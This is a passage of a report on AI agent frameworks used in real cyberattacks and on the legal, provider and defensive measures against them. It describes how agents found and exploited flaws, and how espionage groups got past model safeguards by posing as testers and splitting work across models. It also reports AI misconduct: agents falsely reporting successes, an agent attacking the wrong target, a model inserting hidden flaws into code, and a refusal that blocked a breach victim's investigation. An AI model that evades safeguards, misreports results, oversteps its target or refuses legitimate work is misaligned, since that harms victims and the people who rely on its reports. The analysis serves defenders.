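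ARTEX also makes no attempt to hide by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in a network's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded on 24 November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", and warned that future ones may be built to be quieter. Stealth matters more to a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years than to a thief. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Sabin that criminals may only need to get the data out before anyone stops them. He also said that companies that help victims after a break-in were turning away work, so a victim might notice an attack and still find nobody to deal with it.

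CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Amazon all sell security products, so they benefit from frightening numbers. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 partway through October. Attacks may really have increased, but CrowdStrike had also learned to recognize ARTEX in the meantime and was searching for it. The claims that outsiders can check have held up better. Huntress saw the ConnectWise sign-ins independently of Microsoft, the Korean banks reported their own losses, and anyone who searched could see the consoles Censys reported.

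South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. No security company has established how much the suspects knew about hacking before they downloaded ARTEX, but the police may be able to, because they can question them and examine their computers.

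## Cairn and exploit_agent: agents that find flaws and write attack code

ARTEX runs existing hacking tools, which cannot supply an exploit for an unpublished flaw. Attackers who wanted one had to find a flaw and write the exploit themselves, or pay a specialist. In November 2026, Amazon and Google each described agents that had done this work against real systems. The agents Amazon described found an unknown flaw in medical-imaging software, while those Google described worked out flaws from software makers' published fixes. If agents can do this reliably, attackers will depend much less on other people's tools.

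### Cairn against East Asian universities

Cairn is a free framework that its developer describes as a general-purpose problem-solving engine. The user gives it a starting point and a goal in ordinary language. An AI model then chooses one action at a time, and Cairn records each result as a new fact for the model to use.

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's analysts found a Cairn server that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held the operator's instructions and the agents' output from about 48 hours of attacks, as Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports. The operator had entered a list of addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and a brief instruction to gain command-line access to the machines. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China, based on the Simplified Chinese instructions, the time zone and the choice of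 targets.

One machine ran MONAI Label, a free program that researchers use to mark up medical scans with the help of AI. The agents identified the program, mapped its interface (the requests that other software can send it), and found that its upload function did not properly restrict where files could go. About 11 minutes after they began mapping, they could write files anywhere on the server. In a later session, they used this to take full control of the machine. The IBTimes UK headline *Root Access in 11 Minutes* overstates the speed, since the 11 minutes include neither the takeover nor the time spent on other targets.

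Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in public databases, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. Somebody else could still have known about it privately, but the agents are unlikely to have simply looked it up.

The flaw was new, but it was a familiar kind that an experienced tester would know to check for in an upload function. Probably few people had examined this program closely, because it is specialised research software. Much other software is like it, and agents can inspect programs that human attackers would not have thought worth an afternoon's work.

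According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the operator intervened in one session, giving the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the operator had entered that network using the new flaw, which the agents had found by themselves.

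Universities that used MONAI Label remained exposed for some time. The project published a warning on 18 November and a corrected version on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), a report in Japanese. Amazon published its account between those dates. Until the corrected version came out, owners who read the warning had to protect themselves in other ways, such as taking the server off untrusted networks. The American government then told its agencies to install the fix, Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*.

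### Sixteen hours on one database

The same records show agents working for much longer without success. At one university, they spent about 16 hours trying to run commands on a machine whose database let anyone connect without a password. They performed 148 actions in sequence. They first tried several known ways of turning access to this kind of database into control of the server. When those failed, they used a flaw in another program on the machine to map the internal network, then tried passwords on the services they had found, but that failed too.

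At another university, the agents targeted a server with graphics cards. They compiled about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and research papers. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on several login services, also without success. A single RTX 5090 could test 30,000 guesses against a stolen bcrypt hash in about three seconds at the realistic setting, but the agents had no hashes and had to wait for the university's servers to respond.

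The agents failed despite some sensible work. They collected usernames from research papers, and on the database server they changed their approach several times. A skilled person might have failed too, since some machines have no way in that an outsider can find.

The agents kept guessing passwords long after they had stopped learning anything useful. A wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, so they knew little more after 30,000 guesses than after 100. With MONAI Label, by contrast, each response revealed a little more about how the program handled files. Persistence is much more valuable when each attempt yields information, but the agents apparently didn't consider this when deciding whether to continue. Deng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in earlier agents, which often spent too long on one approach.

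A human attacker has good reason to stop before wasting 16 hours, which would cost $960 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. An agent's time can be far cheaper, so an operator can leave it running on a seemingly hopeless target in case it finds something, although thousands of failed logins may alert the defender.

### How often Cairn succeeds

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report the use of Cairn in real attacks. The other three companies' reports give a better idea of how often Cairn works, though they count different things.

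Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, studied 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026 (*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors*, 2026). The attackers got unauthorised access or took data at 10 of the organisations. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all the operations, and has moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence for China. Seven of the targets belonged to the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four worked in human rights and civil society.

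The operations lasted between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours. In many of them, the operator typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Thirteen ran on GLM-5.2 and twelve on two DeepSeek models, and none of the models refused. For some targets, the attackers seem to have tried the cheaper DeepSeek model first, then the stronger one if that failed.

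The break-ins varied in seriousness. At a semiconductor company, the agents guessed a working credential and used it to create administrator accounts. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Cairn's own log, and agents have often reported successes that did not happen. The operators also helped more than their one-line goals suggest. For one supplier of semiconductor equipment, they gave the agent the company's VPN gateway addresses, along with shared passwords for several sites, which somebody must have gathered beforehand.

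Two other companies tracked criminals who used Cairn to make money. Gambit Security used evidence from an attacker's server to reconstruct a campaign against online retailers. The attacker used Cairn with two other free harnesses, broke into at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 card records. NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels and linked them to three groups, the largest of which had run over 1,100 attack projects.

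| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, July 2026 | More than 460 targets attacked with a different free harness, Hermes, and partly by hand | 3 confirmed successes |
| NorForge, October 2026 | Tasks given to Cairn by the largest group | About one in ten reached its goal |
| Unit 42, November 2026 | At least 19 organisations attacked with Cairn | 10 breached |

The success rates in the table, under 1% in July and over 50% in November, are not directly comparable, so they do not measure improvement. The July campaign used a different harness and DeepSeek as its main model, and Unit 42 counted only successes it could confirm. The November figure counts whole organisations, some of which the attackers tried more than once, and includes any unauthorised access. After the July case, Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers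 AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most AI attacks his team saw were "not very successful".

A low success rate matters less when an attacker can make many attempts. If each task has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who runs 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). NorForge found that successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average, which would be a serious burden for a person but much less of one for an operator who can run many tasks at once. This helps a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, because success elsewhere doesn't make up for failure there.

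Unit 42 concluded that Cairn had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. Most of the flaws it saw were old ones, weak passwords or basic errors in how websites check who is making a request. Amazon's zero-day doesn't contradict this, since the flaw the agents found was a new case of a well-known type of mistake.

### From a security fix to an exploit

Google's case involved a shortcut to finding flaws. When a company releases a new version of a program to fix a flaw, anyone can compare it with the old version to see what changed. If the new version checks something that the old one accepted without checking, the missing check was probably the flaw. An attacker can use the comparison to learn roughly where to look, and the old version is still running on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

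People compared versions this way before agents existed. It takes skill and patience, because a new version may also contain many unrelated changes, and someone still has to write an exploit for the flaw they find. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that attackers increasingly use language models to automate the process.

The most complete example is exploit_agent, a framework that Google Threat Intelligence Group found running on an exposed server and described in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026). The framework was connected to several models, some running on local hardware. Without human involvement, it compared popular web applications before and after security fixes to look for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, including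 one that removed other attackers' programs. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker developed or ran the framework, and victim records suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker used models to automate all of this, including the break-in. Neither Information Age nor Help Net Security reports how many sites exploit_agent got into or what share of its exploits worked. One comment on the server called the system a pilot, so its operator may still have been testing it.

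Working from a fix is considerably easier than finding a zero-day because the fix gives the agent a hint. Hints helped ARTEMIS find flaws it had missed on the university network. Software makers have to keep publishing fixes to keep their customers safe.

The danger to an owner depends on how long the owner takes to install a fix and how long attackers take to produce a working exploit after the fix appears. If the exploit comes first, the system is exposed from then until the owner installs the fix. The invented figures below show the effect of cutting the attackers' time from a week to a day.

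| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed if an exploit takes 7 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 7 | 13 |
| 60 days | 53 | 59 |

Faster exploits change little for owners who wait two months to install a fix, because their systems were already exposed for most of that time. They matter most for fairly careful owners, who used to install fixes before an exploit existed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a fix is public as soon as it is released but protects only the people who have installed it.

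Installing fixes quickly doesn't protect against attacks that begin before the fixes are published. On 21 October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, became public along with their fixes. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that one of the company's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. An agent that compares published versions could not have produced that attempt. Someone had either found the flaws independently or learned of them while they were still secret, and the timing doesn't show whether AI was involved.

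Google's wider figures suggest that exploitation is speeding up. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, or 7.5 a month, and found that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. Google counted 22 in August 2026, almost three times the 2025 monthly average, though that figure covers a single month. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* adds that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them had nearly doubled since January. Google's counts do not separate out attacks that involved AI, and some of the rise in disclosures may come from defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software.

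### What Google means by fully autonomous

Google reported that attackers had automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". In the same report, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Google predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge in the next three to six months, that is, between mid-February and mid-May 2027. Some news coverage described exploit_agent as the first fully autonomous attack, which makes it look as if the prediction had already come true.

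The two statements cover different parts of an attack. In the exploit_agent case, Google says no person was involved between the release of a fix and the attempted break-in. An intruder who gets in still has to explore the network, find something worth taking and remove it. The server held scripts for some of these later steps, but Google does not claim that an agent chose and ran them unaided. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguishes what exploit_agent did from an attack that is autonomous at every stage.

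An attack could be fully autonomous without being sophisticated, for example if an agent broke into a poorly protected website and copied its customer list. Some of the Cairn operations that Unit 42 described may already have come close to this in August, since the operator entered a target and a goal and the agents returned data. Google says that current frameworks mostly find simple flaws and that their attacks are easy to spot.

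OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face unaided in July, though with an unreleased model and an enormous number of attempts. Google's forecast is therefore mainly about when criminals and spies will manage something similar with the models and money available to them. It would be easier to check if "sophisticated" had a precise definition. Google has a commercial interest in the forecast, because it sells security services and recommends its own Gemini models for defence.

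Google's earlier statements show how quickly such judgements go out of date. In May 2026, Google reported the first working zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in early September, Google still had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Attackers were already further along than Google had observed. The article came out on 8 September, the day the Cairn campaign against the universities began, and some of the operations that Unit 42 studied had started in August.

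### Exploits that do not work

A model can also produce an exploit that looks convincing but does nothing. After the two PHP flaws became public, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. Google complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't".

Fake exploits waste defenders' time just when they need it most. Companies look for a working exploit to judge how urgent a flaw is, and a large number of fakes makes this harder. If defenders come to assume that new exploits are fake, they may also react too slowly to a real one.

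Fake exploits are a problem for attackers too, especially unskilled ones. An expert can read the code or try it on a spare machine, but a novice may not know whether an exploit failed because it was fake or because the target was protected. An agent that searches the web for help will find the same fakes, whereas Yu and colleagues had tested the examples they gave their agents.

An agent that can run its code can also correct it, unlike someone who copies an exploit from a chatbot and publishes it. With MONAI Label, the agents could see whether their file had arrived on the server. The hundreds of failed PHP exploits are therefore poor evidence of what an agent with a test machine could do, but they show that a model's claim to have written an exploit is weak evidence that it works until someone has tried it.

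### Whether agents still need ready-made tools

Agents that can write exploits still use other people's software for most of the work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that attackers in the campaigns it covers gave autonomous agents standard tools. A model could write its own network scanner, but that would cost money and might introduce bugs already fixed in Nmap.

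Published attack knowledge also remains useful. The attackers in Unit 42's Cairn study had added a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. After the first attempts failed in the July campaign with Hermes, the agent searched for other published flaws and chose more valuable ones to try. In August, attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations. John Hultquist of Google told Hindustan Times that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unpatched flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

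An agent's own code matters most where no tool exists, as with MONAI Label, or where an existing tool needs adapting. The FortiGate attacker had AI help but could not adapt exploits that failed, and an agent that writes and tests code can now do some of that work. This reduces the skill an attacker needs in a way that another free scanner would not. But the universities' operator also had agents that spent 16 hours on a database without getting in, so attackers cannot yet count on an agent to produce an exploit.

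Custom code also makes some defences less effective. Google found that the frameworks often write a small program for a single use, and a new program will not match a list of known malicious files. The program's effects on the network are harder to disguise. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that unusual data access or a sudden change in activity can expose an attacker who uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. An agent that tries 30,000 logins in six hours causes such a change, whether it uses a well-known password tool or a script it wrote itself.

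## What can restrict the tools, the models or their use

Laws restricted hacking tools long before AI agents existed, and those laws still apply. The companies that run AI models can also refuse to help an attacker, and the owners of computer systems can remove the weaknesses that most attacks rely on. Restrictions on the tools are the oldest of these measures and have probably done the least to stop attackers.

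### Laws on making and supplying tools

The Budapest Convention is a treaty on computer crime that European countries, the United States, Canada and Japan signed in 2001. Article 6 requires members to outlaw making, selling, obtaining or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer. The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, wrote in its explanatory report that the aim was to prevent a black market in such programs.

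After long debate, the drafters limited the ban to programs made primarily for crime, which usually excludes dual-use tools, meaning those with both lawful and criminal uses. They also required intent that someone use the program for an offence, and they exempted tools made for authorised testing. They rejected a ban on only those programs made exclusively for crime because prosecutors could hardly ever prove a case, and a ban on every program a criminal might use because guilt would then depend entirely on intent.

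Intent matters in these laws because lawful users and criminals often use the same program. Britain and Germany both have such laws but apply the intent test differently.

| Law | Programs it covers | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone use the program for an offence |
| Britain, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intent or, for a supplier, belief that criminal use is likely |
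| Germany, Criminal Code, section 202c | Those whose purpose is computer crime | Expecting an offence and accepting that it may happen |

Under the British law set out in *Computer misuse offences*, a supplier who believes that someone will probably use a tool to commit a crime can go to prison for up to two years, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. Security companies objected that this could cover many useful programs and lobbied the government, which then published guidelines, according to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008).

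The Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, explains that possessing a tool is not an offence and that suspicion of misuse does not amount to belief. Prosecutors should consider whether a program has many legitimate users, whether it is sold through normal channels, and who received it. Sending a program to a vetted list of security professionals counts in the supplier's favour, while posting it openly counts against the supplier. Nmap has many legitimate users, but its developers post it openly, so these factors can conflict. The CyberUp Campaign, in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020), argued that only a change in the law could reassure researchers.

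Germany's law took effect in August 2007 and caused similar alarm. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the constitutional court that the law undermined its own aim because administrators and security experts needed the banned tools for their daily work. Rasch (2009) reported in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* that by June 2009 many security companies had announced they were leaving the country, but nobody had been prosecuted. The law may still have deterred criminals, but its harm to lawful businesses was much easier to see than any benefit.

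Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, largely settled the question of dual-use tools in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The complainants included the head of a penetration-testing company and a lecturer who gave his students Nmap, knowing that a few of them had misused such tools. The court declined to take up the complaints because it found that the law did not cover what these people did. Even a program especially suited to crime is covered only if its developer meant it for crime and there is outward evidence of this, for example in the program's design or advertising.

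The court also held that testers may obtain real malware, even from dubious forums, for tests the system's owner has permitted. They run a risk if they pass it on to people they cannot trust. The court agreed with the justice ministry that someone who posts malware openly online probably accepts that others will commit crimes with it.

German law still causes problems for researchers who look for flaws without permission. Unauthorised access is an offence even if the researcher only wants to report the flaw, so preparing for it can be an offence too. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computing society, complains that this prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly. The head of the country's cybersecurity agency has also asked for reform, but the justice ministry could not say when it would come, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. The maximum sentence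 under section 202c has risen from one year to two, according to the current text in lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*.

### When an agent obtains the tool

In Britain it is an offence to obtain a program with the intention of using it to break into a computer. If an operator tells an agent to break into a company's computers, and the agent downloads a password cracker the operator has never heard of, a court would probably treat the download as the operator's own act, since the agent was following his orders. Whether it did would seldom matter much, because the break-in is itself a crime. The maximum sentence for unauthorised access with intent to commit a further offence, such as theft, is five years, compared with two for obtaining the tool.

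A test of intent works less well when an agent attacks the wrong target. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that a person commits the offence of unauthorised access only if they know the access is unauthorised, and that recklessness is not enough. If a British penetration tester's agent mistook a similarly named company for the permitted target, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, the tester would probably not have committed this offence, although the victim might still be able to sue.

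*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) suggests that people who delegate work to an agent should remain responsible for whatever they could have foreseen it doing. This is an ethical claim, not a legal one, but it would give operators a reason to limit what their agents can reach. After the incidents of summer 2026, a professional would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen an agent leaving its target.

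The developer of the attack framework ARTEX said it was for authorised testing. In Germany this would count in the developer's favour, because the constitutional court took the label "security analysis tools" as a sign of lawful purpose. That test is rather easy to satisfy, since anyone can label a program this way. A British prosecutor could instead ask whether the developer believed misuse was likely. This would be harder to deny for someone who kept supplying a framework after reports of widespread misuse.

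In either country, police would first have to find the developer and bring him to court. ARTEX's developer is in China, as are many of the attackers who used it, and some of those attackers appear to work for the state. Police can sometimes reach the users of such tools, as the arrests in South Korea show, but those suspects were accused of theft, which is a crime even without a special law on tools.

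### Export controls

Export controls cover even less of what agents use. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls that apply mainly to products that create, deliver or control intrusion software. These products include the surveillance systems that companies sell to governments. The European Union has similar rules.

Happe and colleagues describe a backlash against the controls between 2015 and 2017. Researchers, software vendors and companies that run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, feared they would need a licence to send details of a flaw abroad. The United States declined to implement the controls as first written, and the members narrowed them to allow ordinary security work.

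The Wassenaar controls generally exempt software that anyone can download freely, so they do not stop an agent from downloading a free framework such as Metasploit. They may make it harder for a company to sell an advanced attack system to a foreign government. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Whether to publish attack tools

Developers can also decide not to publish a tool. People who favour open release argue that attackers will get the tools anyway, and that defenders need the same ones to test their systems. HD Moore made this case for Metasploit, and the Chaos Computer Club made it for hacking tools in general. Small organisations that can't afford a professional can also use open tools to test themselves.

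The case against releasing a hacking tool is that a free one saves attackers the work of building their own. For example, even state spies who had the skill to write something like ARTEX used it. ARTEX was useful to defenders too, but nobody has measured by how much, so it is hard to compare how much it helped each side.

Happe and colleagues give two reasons why agents make the decision harder. A researcher who finds a single flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing an exploit. The developer of an agent that looks for flaws of any kind has no particular maker to warn and no fix to wait for.

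A released agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its code, because people can run it with newer models. Developers of research agents often argued that their prototypes were too weak to help real attackers. After better models came out in late 2025, the developers of one such agent, cochise, reported results 16 to 25 times better.

Developers could add safeguards, such as making the agent ask a person for approval before it attacks. This protects honest testers from accidents but does not stop a criminal, who can approve the attack. Anyone with the source code can also remove the step. Keeping the code secret helps less than it used to, because language models can now work out what a compiled program does.

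Fortra checks buyers before selling them Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intruders, to keep it away from criminals. Criminals used pirated copies for years anyway. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and an association of health-care organisations obtained an American court order to disrupt the servers behind those copies. In 2024, police in several countries had 593 internet addresses linked to the copies taken offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

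Fortra measured this decline itself, and some attackers may have switched to other programs. The decline still suggests that restricting a tool after it has leaked can work to some extent, if its owner keeps enforcing the restrictions for years. Fortra could sue because the copies were pirated, and investigators could find the servers that criminals used to control their victims' machines. ARTEX was free to copy from the start, though defenders could still target the servers that attackers run it on.

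### What code-hosting sites allow

GitHub, which hosts most of these programs, decides which of them to allow. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that attackers were breaking into at the time. Security researchers accused Microsoft, which owns GitHub, of protecting its own product. That June, GitHub changed its rules to explicitly allow dual-use security tools and exploits. It prohibited using the site to support an attack in progress, for example by delivering malware to victims, and kept the right to restrict access to a program during widespread abuse.

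The rules depend more on how people use a program than on what it can do. GitHub can judge that use faster than a court, and it doesn't need to prove intent. But removing a popular program has little effect once people have copied it, because they can repost it there or elsewhere. Removal would still inconvenience a novice, who might not know where else to look or how to tell a working copy from one that contains malware. An agent reduces even this inconvenience, because it can search several sites and read the code.

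### Safeguards on commercial models

The company that runs a model has more control than the author of a tool because it handles every request. It can train the model to refuse, block requests that look like an attack, watch for misuse across many requests and close accounts. Google disabled the accounts and other assets of a Chinese espionage group that was using Gemini models to design an automated attack framework. Help Net Security reports that the group had only tried to build the framework by then. Google also uses what it learns from such cases to improve its filters.

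The main difficulty is that attackers and penetration testers ask for the same things. A request to scan a company's network doesn't prove that the company has agreed to it. The espionage group GTG-1002 took advantage of this by posing as security testers and giving separate copies of Claude only narrow tasks. Another espionage group used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and deceptive emails and to fix errors, with a program for switching between them. If one AI company refused, the group could try another, and each company saw only part of the work.

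Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff there wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. A victim has little time during an attack to persuade a company that its request is genuine. Refusals also depend partly on the harness, as the test on the university network showed, so they can stop an honest tester while someone using a different harness completes the same work.

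Developers can avoid some of these refusals by checking who the user is. For example, a company could confirm a tester's identity and employer, then relax the safeguards on that account. Anthropic has limited its Mythos Preview model to selected users since announcing it in April 2026. It claimed then that the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The restriction is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them.

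Restricted access works best when the developer has few users and knows them. But it favours large firms and established customers over independent researchers and small organisations, who may need the help more. It also lets the developer, or its government, decide who gets to defend themselves well. Happe and colleagues note that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. They warn that countries outside the United States and China have little say in such decisions, because companies from those two countries make most of the leading models.

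A provider also has to protect the accounts it has approved. Anyone who steals a verified tester's key also gets the relaxed safeguards, so these accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

### Open-weight models and stolen access

If one provider refuses an attacker, he can use an open-weight model instead, and nobody can enforce the safeguards on a private copy. An attacker without the hardware to run such a model can pay a company to run it, as most ARTEX and Cairn users seem to have done with Chinese models.

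AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind commercial ones. Even if safeguards made every commercial model refuse every attacker, open-weight models would give attackers similar abilities within roughly that time. The delay could be longer for complex intrusions, where the open-weight models did worse. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, as Anthropic intends with Mythos.

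Stolen access lets attackers use commercial models without an account of their own. In 2026, Google's incident responders investigated several break-ins in which intruders used up a victim's cloud computing and AI allowances. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. $100,000 would pay for almost 1,200 full-length attempts at AISI's 32-step attack, at the price AISI gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

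Criminals also resell this access. Google calls the sellers "LLM Mixers" and found them charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for both leading models and models with their safeguards removed. At these prices, the 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents read in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions would cost between $140 and $35,000.

Stolen access isn't always the cheapest option. AISI's test runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about one cent per million tokens at the developer's own price, well below the cheapest resale price that Google found. The two prices may not be directly comparable because of the discounts for rereading text. Still, an attacker who is satisfied with DeepSeek has little financial reason to buy stolen access. People who pay more probably want a stronger model or an account that can't be traced to them.

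Google describes the cost of leading models and powerful hardware as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. That is probably true for groups that want the best models, but much less so for those that use cheap ones. Some groups avoid the cost by stealing keys for AI services. Google found a server where an automated system was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including such keys.

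Laws may be more useful against the trade in stolen API keys and accounts than against free tools. The Budapest Convention lets countries opt out of parts of Article 6, but every member must at least outlaw the sale and distribution of passwords and similar access data. A stolen API key would very likely count, and its seller can't claim that it is a dual-use tool. If a reseller passes customers' requests through a stolen account without handing over the key, prosecutors might have to bring a different charge, such as fraud.

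Organisations can limit the damage from leaked keys by capping spending on each key and cancelling keys whose use suddenly rises. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before somebody cancelled the credentials. A cap would have stopped the requests sooner, but a cap set too low can interrupt the owner's work.

### Defences at the target

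The owner of a system can defend it without knowing which tool or model an attacker is using. Google reports that attacks with agent frameworks still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but are faster and more numerous. Measures that worked against human attackers therefore still work, and each raises at least one of the four barriers again.

| Measure | What the attacker then needs | Barrier raised |
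|---|---|---|
| A second factor at login | A way to trick the user, or a credential that works without a login | Skill and time |
| Prompt installation of fixes | An exploit for an unpublished flaw, or a very fast one for a new fix | Tools and skill |
| Management pages closed to the internet | A way into the internal network first | Skill and time |
| Limits on failed logins | Far longer to guess each password | Time |
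| Automated response to suspicious activity | A new credential or way in after each alarm | Time and running costs |

A strong password, a second factor or a closed management page would probably have stopped the first stage of the FortiGate break-ins of early 2026. An agent would have faced the same obstacles. It could try to trick an employee into approving a login, but this takes longer than using a known password and gives the employee a chance to report it.

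A second factor also has limits, because it doesn't protect credentials that work without anyone signing in, such as the application credential stolen in the ConnectWise attack. Owners can reduce this risk by giving each application only the access it needs and by replacing its credentials regularly. Regular replacement would also have helped the Greek government body, where Vapor Panda used keys that had leaked years earlier.

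Installing fixes promptly has become more important and more difficult. Mozilla recorded 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Happe and colleagues attribute 271 of the fixes in a single version to Mythos Preview. Firefox users benefit because their browsers normally update themselves. A hospital or factory that has to test every update before installing it has more trouble keeping up, which gives attackers who study the fixes more time.

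Software makers also need people to check what AI finds. In early 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. The share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to 5%. Reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. Companies that depend on free software could help by paying people to check reports and fix flaws, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed.

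Attackers can also hide new flaws in changes they offer to a project, as Mythos 5 tried to do during AISI's tests. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated checks caught only about 62% of such changes, and an attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence. These figures suggest that a person should still read proposed changes, though busy maintainers may be tempted to let AI approve them.

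Automated response matters more as attacks get faster. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers made more than 200 apparently successful sign-ins in under four minutes, so an analyst who read the alert ten minutes later would have been too late. A system that cancelled the credential within a minute might have stopped about three-quarters of the sign-ins. However, each customer would have seen only one or a few sign-ins by an application it trusted. ConnectWise and Microsoft were better placed to see the whole pattern, so suppliers with access to many customers need automated response most.

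Blocking suspicious internet addresses is less reliable. In another case that Google investigated, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run agents that stole thousands of credentials from others in under six hours. The attacks came from the organisation's legitimate addresses, and the agents switched between addresses without help. A defender would have had a better chance of detecting the attacks by watching what the agents did after they connected.

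An automated system can also make harmful mistakes, such as locking out staff during an emergency. Attackers can trigger lockouts to disrupt a business, and if the system uses a language model, they can hide instructions for the model in the data it reads. Most organisations could sensibly start by automating actions that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a credential, and leaving decisions like shutting down a hospital's network to a person.
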